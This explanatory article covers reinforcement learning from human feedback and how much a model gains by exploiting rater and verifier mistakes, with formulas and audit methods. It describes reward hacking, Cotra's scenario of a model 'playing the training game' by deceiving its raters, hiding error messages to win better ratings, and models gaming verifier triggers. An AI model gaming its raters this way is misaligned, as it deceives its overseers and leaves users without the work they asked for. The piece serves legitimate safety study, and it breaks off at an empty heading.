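# Rater mistakes and the incentive to game human feedback

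## How ratings train a model, and why rater mistakes matter

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI models on people's judgements of their outputs. Developers use it when they cannot specify a good output in advance but a person can recognise one, such as a helpful answer or a clear summary. Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised the modern form in 2017, and it became widely known through OpenAI's ChatGPT. Because the people who judge the outputs sometimes make mistakes, a model can earn a high score either by doing what its developers wanted or by producing something the judges wrongly approve. People disagree about how much a model can gain from these mistakes and whether the gain is large enough to change what it learns.

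### How a rating becomes behaviour

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the training method that OpenAI established in 2022 with its InstructGPT model. Developers start with a language model that can only continue text and train it on example questions and answers until it responds to requests. People then compare answers to the same prompt and mark which they prefer. The developers use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score predicting how good people would think it is. In the last stage, the language model writes several answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the better-scored answers more likely. This process repeats over many prompts.

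The usual way of fitting a reward model, known as the Bradley–Terry model, ties the gap between two scores to the chance that a person prefers one answer to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores. An answer one point ahead should win about 73% of comparisons, and one two points ahead about 88%. Fitting means choosing scores that make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. The calculation doesn't include whether A really was better than B. If people regularly prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, a reward model that predicts their preferences well will score the confident wrong answer higher.

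The last stage also rewards answers for scoring well, whether or not they are correct. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) gives this stage's objective as the average score from the reward model plus a regularising term, often a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Suppose the model writes four answers that score 8, 6, 5 and 5, for an average of 6. A common type of algorithm raises the probability of the first answer, lowers that of the two 5s and leaves that of the 6 roughly unchanged. The first answer's probability rises by the same amount whether it scored 8 by being right or by fooling someone.

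Here, "rater" means whoever or whatever assigns the score, whether a person, a reward model, or an AI judge (a language model that reads an output and grades it). A verifier, such as a set of software tests, is an automatic rater that only accepts or rejects an output.

### Two policies that differ only where the rater errs

Suppose a shop owner asks a model for a program that sorts sales records by date. Some records are dated 03/04, which could mean 3 April or 4 March. One program sorts the records with clear dates and lists the others for the owner to settle. Another guesses the unclear dates and prints a complete, tidy table. A rater who looks only at the table may well prefer the second program, because the first program's table looks unfinished.

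In machine learning, a policy is what a model does in each situation it meets. A task-doing policy aims to do the task as intended, whatever the score, so it flags the unclear rows. A rater-satisfying policy aims for the highest score and does the task only where doing so earns that score, so it writes different programs for different raters. It flags the unclear rows if the rater will check them, because a guess would lose marks, and guesses if the rater won't.

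When a rater's scores rank the possible outputs in their true order of quality, the highest-scoring output is also the best one. On such tasks, a policy that aims to satisfy the rater earns the same reward as an equally skilled policy that aims to do the task, so training favors neither. The reward advantage is the average reward of the rater-satisfying policy minus that of the task-doing policy, and all of it comes from tasks where the rater is wrong.

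A policy can gain this advantage without understanding anything about its raters. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes an early experiment in which researchers used human ratings to train a claw to grab a ball. The claw learned to move between the camera and the ball, so that it appeared to be grasping the ball. The raters saw only a flat image of the three-dimensional scene, so they could not tell the difference and gave the claw high reward. This is reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises while the intended result stays the same or gets worse. Through trial and error, training had found a single mistake that raters made with one fixed camera view.

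### Playing the training game

A model that understood its raters could deliberately look for their errors and do the task properly everywhere else. Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022) gives the best-known account of how this might happen. Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, imagined a company named Magma that trains a single powerful model, Alex, to do scientific research. Alex first learns to predict text and video and to imitate people working at computers. Magma then trains it by reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks, from mathematics puzzles to business advice, with rewards based mostly on human judgement. Cotra assumes that this training works, that Magma is racing to build the most capable model it can, and that it takes only the obvious safety measures. She presents the story as a simplified case, not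 her main forecast.

Much of the argument depends on what Alex knows. Cotra expects it to have high "situational awareness", meaning it could reason about being a model in training and about the people who score it. It would learn about these people from the training itself, since every rating carries some information about what they look for, what they fail to understand and which biases they have. Magma would also want Alex to be good at machine-learning research, which includes designing reward signals for models much like itself. Cotra compares Alex to an English major who knows how a professor's politics affect essay grades.

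In 2022 this was mostly speculation, and Cotra wrote that the models of the time lacked the awareness and creativity to behave this way. There is more evidence now. Ngo and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of test questions on topics such as a model's own architecture and training. According to Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Christiano told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that AI systems can notice when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what they believe the evaluator wants.

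Cotra says Alex would use its knowledge to "play the training game". It would make its behaviour look as desirable as possible to Magma's researchers, and knowingly disregard what they intended whenever that conflicted with reward.

Raters' blind spots would give a model several ways to earn reward by gaming their feedback. On some questions the raters are mistaken, so an honest answer earns less than the answer they already believe. In Cotra's example, the Catholic Church trains Alex in the 1400s, and if Alex had worked out that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would get more reward for hiding it. Charm can also sway raters. A friendlier barista gets better tips for the same coffee, and Alex could likewise present itself as kinder, harder-working or more like-minded than its work justified. People also underweight some harms, particularly rare disasters and harms spread thinly over many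 people. Alex might make a supply chain cheaper to run day to day but more exposed to a rare and very costly shortage, and its raters would see only the savings.

Cotra argues that more careful raters would not remove the incentive, because whatever errors they still made would be worth exploiting. In her view, honesty can earn as much reward as playing the training game only if training contains no situation in which Alex could realise that deceit would earn more. If there are a few such situations, the highest-scoring strategy is to behave well in general and watch for them.

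This claim is hard to fault as a statement about which policy scores highest, but it is weaker than it may sound. Cotra explains in a footnote to the post that by "incentivized" she means only that Alex would get more reward for playing the training game than for other patterns of behaviour. Whether training would actually find that pattern is a separate question, though she believes it would. The argument from blind spots shows only that the reward advantage is above zero, and it could still be tiny.

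### The case that there is little to gain

If raters are nearly always right, a policy that exploits their mistakes earns the same reward as an honest one on nearly every task, so its average advantage is close to zero. To gain even that advantage, a model must predict which few tasks the rater will misjudge. When it predicts wrongly, the rater notices the bad output, and the model loses reward that an honest attempt would have earned. Correct ratings also reinforce the habits that produce good work, and a model may acquire those habits long before it can predict raters' mistakes well enough to exploit them.

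A reader posting as "Not Relevant" made a version of this argument in the discussion beneath Cotra's post. Once a model has reliable ways of doing what people want, the reader wrote, the pressure on it to value reward for its own sake "seems very weak", because the two goals would lead to different behavior only through operator error or similarly rare events. Cotra disagreed about the frequency, which neither of them had measured. She thought a model could do slightly better in basically every complex training episode by thinking about the reward and being a little less than forthright.

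The number matters because Cotra also made a concession. If a policy of always being honest received almost as much reward as the training game, she wrote, it seemed possible, though far from certain, that the model would learn honesty instead, because it was simpler or more natural to learn. She expected the gap in reward to be too large for that, because people have large blind spots. Someone who thinks raters are good, or that developers can make them good, can accept her reasoning and still reject her conclusion.

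### Judges and tests in place of people

When Cotra wrote, people naturally pictured a rater as a person reading an answer. By 2026, software was supplying much of the reward, partly because it is cheaper. Lambert puts the price of a single human preference at a dollar or more, and sometimes above ten dollars a prompt, while a judgement from a strong AI model costs less than a cent. Another reason is that developers now train more on tasks that a verifier can check, such as mathematics and programming. The Chinese company DeepSeek made this method popular with its R1 model. It used only about 5% of its computing on this later phase of training, and the share at leading developers has grown since. More training against a rater gives a model more chances to produce answers that the rater wrongly rewards.

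AI judges also make a different sort of mistake. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human feedback is noisy but has little bias, while AI feedback has little noise and more bias. This difference may matter as much to the reward advantage as the error rate does. A model is rewarded only some of the time for a bug that one tired person misses and the next catches, but it is rewarded every time for a bug that a judge always overlooks. Replacing people with an AI judge could therefore increase the reward advantage even if the judge errs no more often than they do.

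Developers' instructions to judges can also add errors. For tasks with no checkable answer, developers often give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria written for that prompt. Lambert reprints one for a request a museum curator might make, for five obscure artefacts to show in an exhibition on ancient mysteries. Its ten criteria include listing exactly five artefacts, choosing each from a different culture, and conveying intrigue. Accuracy is mentioned only once, in a criterion about clear and organised writing. A model that invented an artefact with a good story behind it could appear to satisfy nearly all the other criteria, and would lose reward only if the judge happened to know that the artefact wasn't real.

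AI judges disagree enough to affect what models learn. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained one small model on medical and scientific questions using rubrics and five AI judges. The results varied substantially with the choice of judge alone, so at least some of the judges must have been rewarding something other than the best answers. It is also not obvious what to check a judge against. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) takes one large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as its standard of correctness and trains other judges to reproduce that model's scores, which makes a controlled experiment possible. In ordinary use, a model trained on such a judge's scores could gain reward from the judge's departures from the standard and from any mistakes in the standard itself.

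Verifiers are less safe than their pass-or-fail results make them look, because tests cover only the cases that someone thought to include. If the tests for the shop owner's program contain no ambiguous dates, the program that guesses will still pass every time.

The first thing to assess in a training setup is the size of the reward advantage from exploiting rater mistakes. This depends on how often the rater errs, how much extra reward each error gives, and whether the model can predict the errors. Whether the advantage is large enough to change what training produces also depends on what keeps the model doing the task, including its initial habits and any penalty for departing from them. An advantage that is harmless today may become harmful as models take on work that their raters cannot follow. In the interview that Patel (2026) published as *Paul Christiano*, Christiano expects better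 graders and fixes for known reward hacks to help for the next few generations of models. It is unclear whether the advantage will grow faster than raters improve after that.

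## Calculating the reward advantage from rater mistakes

A rater's score is the output's true value plus the rater's error. The true value is the score the output would get from a judge who knew everything relevant and applied the developers' intentions without mistakes. The error is positive when the rater overrates the output and negative when the rater underrates it.

score = true value + rater error

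Averaging both parts over all the tasks in training gives each policy an average true value, V, and an average error, E. With S for the rater-satisfying policy and T for the task-doing policy, the reward advantage is

advantage = [V(S) − V(T)] + [E(S) − E(T)]

The first bracket can't be above zero, because the task-doing policy aims at true value and an equally skilled policy that aims at something else won't produce more of it on average. So the advantage is at most the second bracket, the difference between the two policies' average errors.

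The user loses whatever part of that difference the model doesn't get as extra reward, and this loss can be much larger than the reward advantage. Suppose the shop owner's program that lists the unclear dates is truly worth 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the rater gives it 0.6. The program that guesses is worth 0.4, but the rater gives it 0.8. The rater has underrated one program by 0.3 and overrated the other by 0.4, a difference of 0.7. Of this, 0.2 is the model's extra reward for guessing, and 0.5 is value that the owner loses.

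Errors that affect both policies equally cancel out. A rater who marks everything 0.3 too high gives neither policy an advantage. Overrating a kind of bad work also makes no difference if neither policy would produce it. If no error is larger than e, the advantage can't exceed 2e, because at worst the rater overrates one policy's output by e and underrates the other's by e.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, proved a closely related result for raters who see only part of what a model does and rate it by what they believe happened. In one example, an AI assistant installs software and can hide the error messages when an installation fails. If the user takes the absence of error messages as a good sign, hiding a failure earns a better rating than showing it.

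Lang and colleagues separate a rater's overestimates from underestimates and compare the policy that gets the best ratings with the policy that is truly best. When the best-rated policy is not truly the best, it must either increase the rater's overestimates, which they call deceptive inflation, or give up some true value to reduce the rater's underestimates, which they call overjustification, or do both. An assistant that clutters its output with long logs to prove it did the work is overjustifying. At least one must occur because the difference in average error in the equation above is the rise in overestimates plus the fall in underestimates, which can't be positive unless one of them is.

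They also describe a case in which the difference disappears. A rater who knew the model's exact policy and reasoned perfectly about its results could give ratings that were correct on average without looking at anything. They call this case unrealistic, and it would be especially unrealistic during training, when the policy keeps changing.

### Frequency times cost

The upper bound is hard to apply, because nobody knows the true value of every output. There is a simpler case in which scores are enough. An exploitable case is a task on which some worse output would score higher than the best honest output the model could produce. On every other task the two policies do the same, so the whole advantage comes from the exploitable cases:

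advantage = share of exploitable cases × average extra reward in each

Suppose a training run has 1,000 tasks, 50 of them exploitable. On each of the 50, the output that fools the rater earns 0.6 more reward than the best honest output. The rater-satisfying policy gains 50 × 0.6 = 30 points over the run, an average of 0.03 per task.

A rater's error rate on ordinary outputs can be higher or lower than the share of exploitable cases. Some mistakes can't be exploited. If a rater gives 0.7 to an answer that deserves 0.9, the model can't take advantage of the mistake as long as every worse answer still scores below 0.7. A rater who judges every honest answer correctly may also approve a bad answer that nobody has shown them yet, and the measured error rate would miss that case.

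The figure of 0.03 also assumes that the rater-satisfying policy is as good at the work itself as the task-doing policy. If it scored 0.032 lower on each of the other 950 tasks, it would lose its whole 30-point advantage. The figure also assumes that the policy recognises every exploitable case and never mistakes another task for one. Finally, it assumes that working out what the rater will approve doesn't lower the policy's reward. Training runs usually cap the length of an answer, so reasoning about the rater can use up space that the model needs for the task.

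Real models won't meet these conditions exactly. Suppose the model recognises only half of the exploitable cases. It also mistakenly tries to fool the rater on 2% of the other 950 tasks, losing a full point each time.

| Type of task | Number | Change in reward on each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitable, and the model recognises it | 25 | +0.6 | +15 |
| Exploitable, but the model misses it | 25 | 0 | 0 |
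| Not exploitable, but the model tries to fool the rater | 19 | −1 | −19 |
| Not exploitable, and the model does the task | 931 | 0 | 0 |
| All tasks | 1,000 | | −4 |

The advantage is now about −0.004 per task, so the model would do slightly better by never trying to fool the rater. The general formula is

advantage = p × q × g − (1 − p) × f × l − c

where p is the share of exploitable cases, q the recognition rate and g the extra reward in each recognised case. On the other tasks, f is the share where the model wrongly tries to fool the rater and l is what it loses each time. The last term, c, is the average cost of modelling the rater, which the table leaves at zero.

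A negative advantage doesn't give lasting protection. With 0.6 to gain and 1 to lose, an attempt to fool the rater raises the model's reward on average if its chance of success is above 1/1.6, or 62.5%. In the table, 25 of the model's 44 attempts succeed, which is 57%. A model that could tell its safer attempts from its riskier ones would make only the safer ones, and its advantage would be positive again. Even without such caution, fairly small improvements would make the advantage positive, such as raising the recognition rate from 50% to 64% or reducing wrong attempts from 2% of the other tasks to 1.5%. The advantage therefore depends heavily on how well models recognise exploitable cases, which only evidence from training can settle.

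### Random slips and predictable errors

A model can recognise an exploitable case only if something about the task or the output indicates that the rater will get it wrong. Random slips can't be predicted this way. They also don't make bad outputs score better than good ones on average, as long as the rater is right more often than chance.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked this out for a verifier that makes two kinds of random mistake. A false acceptance gives a bad output a good score, and a false rejection gives a good output a bad score. If the verifier pays 1 for each output it accepts, the average reward for a good output exceeds that for a bad one by

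J = 1 − false-acceptance rate − false-rejection rate

Suppose the verifier accepts 20% of bad outputs and rejects 10% of good ones. Good outputs then earn an average reward of 0.9 and bad ones 0.2, so J, the difference between them, is 0.7. A policy that switched from good outputs to bad ones would gain 0.3 from the difference in error but lose 1 in true value, for an advantage of −0.7. In this example, random mistakes reduce the reward for good outputs, but good outputs still earn more than bad ones.

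Rad and colleagues predict that a model will improve while J is above zero, though more slowly than with a perfect verifier, learn nothing at zero, and get worse below zero. Their experiments on Python programming tasks showed the same turning point. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) found that moderate noise did little damage. When both error rates rose from 5% to 30%, the best average score on unit tests fell only from 0.892 to 0.869, though the experiments used a single random seed.

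*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of mistaken verifiers and concludes that random errors mostly slow learning, but can also lower a model's final accuracy when training has a fixed budget or a penalty for drifting from the starting model. One Llama model collapsed when researchers flipped the rewards on 30% of questions, even though J was still 0.4. Random errors can therefore make a model worse at its task without giving it any reason to study its raters.

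Predictable errors can give a model a reward advantage. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models to add and subtract decimal numbers, using a verifier with deliberate mistakes. In one version, the verifier accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. That word worked on every task, so a model didn't need to recognise which tasks were exploitable, and its recognition rate was in effect 100%.

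Accuracy depended heavily on which word was rewarded. According to Gupta and Joshi, it reached 85.6% with an accurate verifier, stalled at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly", and fell to 0.6% when it was "python". With "Certainly", the model put the word at the start and mostly went on to reason correctly. With "python", it wrote what looked like computer code and made up the result. Both words earned the same reward, but the behaviour that came with them had very different effects on true value.

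Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage, which is how much better or worse the outputs containing the trigger are, by the true score, than the model's average output for the same question. Triggers that were common at the start and tended to appear in bad outputs led to collapse. Common triggers that tended to appear in good outputs led to a plateau, because nearly every answer soon earned full reward and the model had little left to learn from. Rare triggers that tended to appear in bad outputs usually faded before the model could learn them. Gupta and Joshi add that a model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

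The overall error rate was a poor predictor of harm. Egashira and colleagues also tested a verifier that accepted wrong answers close enough to the right one, whether too high or too low, and then a version that accepted near misses on one side only. The one-sided verifier made fewer mistakes at the start of training but did more harm, apparently because it led the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

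### False acceptances and false rejections

A false acceptance adds to the reward advantage only when an honest attempt would have scored less. In the arithmetic experiments, a correct answer earned full reward with or without the magic word, so the word raised the reward only when the model would otherwise have been wrong. The same verifier mistake therefore adds more reward for a weaker model. The models began by solving about 20% of the problems and reached about 90% with an accurate verifier. Always using the word would have raised the average reward by about 0.8 per task at the start, but by only 0.1 for a model that already solved 90%.

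A false acceptance also adds nothing to the advantage if it rewards both policies equally. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied this with real software tests. One group of small models trained on programming tasks with about three tests each, while another trained on the same tasks with about a hundred different tests each. The smaller test sets accepted the same wrong programs every time, so these mistakes could not average out.

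The models did not learn to exploit the rater's mistakes. The mistakes inflated the reward in training by 8.37 percentage points, but on new tasks the two groups ended only 0.20 points apart. About half of the reward from apparent false acceptances went to programs that were definitely wrong. The share of such programs was already at its long-run level in the first steps of training, and untrained models wrote the same wrong programs. These programs look like mistakes that a task-doing policy would also make. That policy's average error then includes the same undeserved reward, so the difference between the policies is close to zero. Zhang tested models of at most 1.5 billion parameters for 400 steps and makes no claim about larger models or longer training, where a model might start to seek out the rater's mistakes.

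False rejections can also create a reward advantage for gaming, because they lower the score of honest work. Egashira and colleagues tested an extreme case where the verifier rejected every answer it classified as English, so almost all correct answers failed at first. One model then learned to answer in Chinese, and another learned to insert repeated English words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic, so the false rejections mainly delayed their learning. The reward advantage in this case was very large, and the loss of true value was fairly small, at least for a user who only wanted the numerical answer.

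A rejection that the model can't avoid has no such effect. If a verifier fails every answer on some topic, both policies get no reward there. The model learns nothing about the topic, but it also gets no incentive to game the verifier.

It is unclear whether the direction of random errors matters much. Gupta and Joshi report that with J fixed at 0.3, the models of Rad and colleagues scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, against 20.8 with no errors. But *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* warns against drawing a general rule from such comparisons, because swapping the two rates can also change the verifier's overall accuracy. Direction matters more clearly for predictable errors, because a model can use a false acceptance to earn the reward without doing the task at all, whereas getting round a false rejection usually still requires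 doing the task, but in an unusual form.

The two can also occur together, as in the heliocentrism example from *Without specific countermeasures*. If the rater grades pass or fail, lying on that question earns a full point more than answering truthfully, however good the model is at astronomy.

### Yudkowsky's claim and the label-noise objection

The best-known argument that rater errors are predictable comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Point 20 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons Yudkowsky expects advanced AI to be lethal, is that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The theory that best predicts people's ratings must therefore include their mistakes, and a system that learned this theory would correctly predict higher scores for outputs that cause raters to err. Yudkowsky concludes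 that a system which perfectly learned and perfectly maximised the ratings would kill the people who gave them.

In Zack Davis's dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, the pessimist, Doomimir, similarly argues that raters will make mistakes, so training will push a model towards playing the training game. The optimist, Simplicia, finds this plausible as philosophy but can't reconcile it with experimental evidence that neural networks tolerate large numbers of wrong labels. She asks why biased ratings wouldn't lead to "a small performance reduction, rather than … death".

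Her evidence matches a result in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017). Rolnick, Veit and colleagues trained networks to read handwritten digits, adding as many as 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. At the highest level, only about 11 labels in 101 were right, but the best network still read more than 90% of new digits correctly. This was possible because the random labels were spread over all ten digits. Each wrong label appeared about 10 times in 101, so the right label was still the most common, and a network that settled on the most common label would be correct.

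Rolnick and colleagues also tried skewing the wrong labels towards particular digits, with 20 noisy labels for each clean one. Accuracy held up as long as the right label was slightly more common than any wrong one. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar limit for errors spread evenly over K possible labels. With enough data, certain networks can reach the best possible accuracy if the share of wrong labels is below (K − 1)/K. For ten digits the limit is 90%, the point where the right label stops being the most common.

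These results don't apply to exploitable cases, because the rater's usual verdict in those cases is wrong. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the shop program that lists the unclear dates. The other 40% are mistaken, but a reward model that fits the ratings will still score the better program about 0.4 points higher. If only 40% prefer it, the reward model will score the program that guesses higher by the same amount. Collecting more ratings averages out occasional random mistakes, but if most raters make the same mistake, it only strengthens the evidence for the wrong score.

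Simplicia's objection therefore answers worries about random slips well, but it is a weak answer to Yudkowsky, whose point is about errors that most raters share. It is still useful for estimating the advantage. If a rater gives 300 wrong verdicts on 1,000 tasks and 250 of them are random slips, at most the other 50 are likely to reward gaming. Multiplying the full error rate by the extra reward would then overstate the advantage sixfold.

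In the digit experiments, Rolnick and colleagues also assumed that the wrong labels came from a random process, not an adversary, and their networks could not affect which images were mislabeled. But in reinforcement learning, a model produces the outputs that its raters judge, so it can learn to produce more of whatever they misjudge.

How predictable an error is also depends on the model predicting it. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), an OpenAI study of strong models that learn from the labels of weaker ones, examines this in an appendix. It compares errors that the strong model could imitate perfectly with purely random errors and with a mixture of both. Besides the accuracy of the labels, the structure of the errors had a major effect on what the strong model learned. Similarly, a bias in human raters might be regular enough for one model to learn but too subtle for a less capable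 one.

Yudkowsky's argument is about a system that predicts and maximises ratings perfectly. In the example of 1,000 tasks, such a system would gain the full advantage of 0.03 per task. But Yudkowsky doesn't estimate how many exploitable cases real raters leave, or how many of them a real model would find. Even if rater errors are as regular as Yudkowsky describes, the advantage could be ten times larger than in the example or a hundred times smaller.

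## Measuring how often raters are wrong

Developers can measure a rater's mistakes with an audit, which is a slower, more reliable check of outputs the rater has already scored. An audit estimates how often the rater errs on a model's current outputs and how much those errors change the reward.

### Deciding what counts as correct

Auditors must first decide what the rater was supposed to reward. SWE-bench, a widely used set of programming tasks, shows why this matters. Each task gives a model a real bug report from an open-source project, and the model succeeds if its patch (a change to the code) passes the project's tests. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) looked for passing patches that behaved differently from the human fix, and estimated that 11.0% of passing patches were incorrect.

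METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) used a stricter standard. METR, which evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project's code, whether they would accept 265 AI patches that had passed the tests. After METR adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions, roughly half of the patches would still not be accepted. Some failed only because the code was untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Those patches count as false acceptances by the tests if the developer wants code that people can maintain, but not if the developer only wants code that works.

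A tougher rater can also be wrong. In the experiment with small and large test sets, Zhang used written rules to check all 2,821 apparent false acceptances and found that only about half were actually mistakes. Treating the larger test sets as always correct would have roughly doubled the measured number of false acceptances.

### Checking a sample of outputs

The auditor next draws a random sample of outputs that the rater has scored. Sampling accepted and rejected outputs separately helps, because a single sample may contain very few of one kind. The outputs should also come from the model in training, since a judge can be more accurate on one writer's work than on another's. *BenGER* (2026) compared AI judges with blind human graders on German law problems. The average AI grade was within 0.01 points of the average human grade. But when the judges and graders scored whether an answer reached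 the right result, the correlation between their grades was 0.76 for answers written by people and only 0.62 for answers written by AI.

Reviewers then re-check the sample with more time and information than the rater had. They might run a program that the rater only read, or compare an answer with a reference solution. They shouldn't know the rater's verdict, because it could sway them. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of another set of programming tasks, SWE-Bench Pro, in which five engineers formed their own judgement of each suspect task before they saw the automated analysis. METR hid whether a person or an AI had written each patch, but told the maintainers that the patches had passed the tests, which may have made their reviews more lenient.

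Reviewers make mistakes too, and an audit should measure how often. METR gave maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers approved only 68%. METR therefore compared the approval rate for AI patches with 68% rather than 100%. Experts can also miss many errors when they check someone else's verdict. In *EduPanel* (2026), a test of an AI judge of teaching videos, researchers planted errors in the judge's assessments. Experts caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct assessments.

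The results should separate false acceptances from false rejections. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), researchers compared an AI judge with human reviewers on answers to questions about statutes. Scaled to 1,000 answers, the results were:

| | Reviewers called it correct | Reviewers called it incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge accepted it | 612 | 9 |
| AI judge rejected it | 108 | 271 |

The judge agreed with the reviewers on 88.3% of answers. It accepted 9 of the 280 bad answers, a false-acceptance rate of 3.2%, and rejected 108 of the 720 good ones, a false-rejection rate of 15%. Of the 621 answers it accepted, 9 were bad, or 1.4%. Any of these last three percentages could be called the judge's "error rate", so auditors need to state which denominator they used.

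The auditor also needs to record how much each error changed the reward. If the judge gives one point for each accepted answer, its false acceptances added 9 undeserved points and its false rejections withheld 108 deserved ones. With graded scores, the auditor can subtract the reviewers' score from the rater's for each output. Raising a score from 0.5 to 0.6 and raising it from 0 to 1 each count as one error, but the second gives a model ten times as much undeserved reward.

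Once developers know both rates, they can correct the judge's totals on answers that nobody has audited. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains that the share of answers a judge accepts is generally a biased estimate of the share that are correct. The usual correction is

share correct = (share accepted − false-acceptance rate) / (1 − false-acceptance rate − false-rejection rate)

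The legal judge accepted 62.1% of answers. The formula gives (0.621 − 0.032) / 0.818, or 72%, which matches the reviewers' figure. The denominator is the same J that determines how fast a model learns from a verifier with random errors. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises developers not to apply one model's measured error rates to another without justification.

### How many outputs to check

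If a share e of the rater's acceptances are wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen acceptances contain no errors is (1 − e)^n. When an audit finds none, it rules out with 95% confidence any value of e that would have made this result less than 5% likely:

0.99^299 ≈ 0.05

0.999^2,995 ≈ 0.05

If reviewers check n acceptances and find no errors, the share of wrong acceptances is probably below about 3/n. For example, if they find no errors in about 300 acceptances, the share is probably below 1%. To show that it is below 0.1%, they would need to check about 3,000 and find no errors.

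This limit applies to the share of acceptances that are wrong. The share of bad outputs that the rater accepts can be much higher. Suppose 10% of a model's outputs are bad and the rater accepts 90% of all outputs. If 1% of the acceptances are wrong, the wrongly accepted outputs are 0.9% of all outputs and 9% of the bad ones. To set a 1% upper limit on the share of bad outputs accepted, the auditor would need about 300 bad outputs, all of which the rater had rejected.

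Many published audits are too small to support such limits. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) had people judge 100 valid and 100 invalid outputs without seeing a verifier's verdicts, and found that the verifier was wrong on 2% of each group. Two errors in 100 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.2% to 7%. METR found that the tests had wrongly rejected patches on 1 of 27 programming tasks, where the true rate could be as high as 19%.

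The calculation also assumes that the sampled outputs are independent. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 between an answer checker's failures on eight answers to the same question. At that level, 300 outputs drawn in groups of eight provide about as much information as 64 independent ones. Taking one output per question avoids the problem.

Imperfect reviewers weaken the limit further. If they catch only 44% of errors, as in *EduPanel*, they must check about 680 acceptances without finding a mistake to establish the 1% limit. If they wrongly object to 1% of good outputs, they will report about 30 errors in 3,000 even when the rater made none. In *SynthAVE* (2026), two experienced annotators checked the same 400 product labels. One would have overturned 3.0% of them and the other 1.2%. An audit measuring rates this low needs a second check of every reported error.

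### Agreement and accuracy

Developers commonly report how often raters agree with each other, because they can calculate this without knowing the correct verdicts. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT in 2022, its raters agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. A figure like this doesn't show how often the raters were right.

Suppose two raters answer yes-or-no questions and each is wrong 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both are right on 64% of questions and both are wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. If they make exactly the same mistakes, they agree on every question, but each is still wrong 20% of the time.

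AI judges share many of their mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports a comparison in which all the judges were wrong on the same 17% to 32% of cases in most of the test sets, and on 64% in the worst. No method of picking one judge's score would have given the right answer in those cases. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

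Raters can also share a tendency to err in one direction. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four AI judges and human raters assessed 50 responses. The judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician 16, 16, 12 and 10 times, and stricter only 1, 3, 3 and 4 times. A majority vote among the judges would usually preserve that leniency. However, the comparison depends on which clinician is treated as correct, and the human raters did not fully agree with each other.

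Agreement can still help find errors. In *SynthAVE*, the AI panel had disagreed on all 12 labels that reviewers overturned. But the audit included only about 100 unanimous labels, so up to 3% of such labels could still be wrong.

### Seeded test questions

A cheaper check is to mix questions with known answers into a rater's ordinary work. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) argues that these questions should have very certain answers and look like the others, so that raters can't spot them and try hard only on those. In experiments with paid annotators, questions chosen this way revealed the annotators' behaviour better than standard attention checks did.

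Seeded questions need answers that are certain, which are hard to find for language tasks because people can reasonably prefer different answers. This requirement also favours easy questions, so a rater can get all of them right and still misjudge the harder cases, where a model has more to gain. Raters who are paid by their results may also adjust their effort to the test. In the model of bonus pay that Liu and colleagues analyse, quadrupling the number of seeded questions only slightly more than halves the remaining randomness in who earns the bonus.

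Developers can test a verifier in a similar way, by giving it outputs built to be right or wrong. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) start from a correct solution and create near misses, which should fail, by removing a step or slightly changing a value. They also create versions with a harmless addition, which should still pass. They applied this to 146 customer-service tasks from the τ²-bench benchmark. On 33 tasks, the verifier rejected an agent that did nothing but accepted at least one near miss, and it caught only 53% of the near misses on average. On another 23, an agent that did nothing received full marks.

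They also tested an AI judge that scores 500 tasks in a benchmark called MCP-Atlas. Its instructions allow numbers to be up to 5% off, but it rejected answers that were 4% off on 100 tasks and accepted answers that were 6% off on 40. When it scored identical input twice, its verdict changed on 72 tasks. Repeating judgements helps separate random slips from consistent errors, which matter more to the reward advantage.

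### Assertive wording hides factual errors

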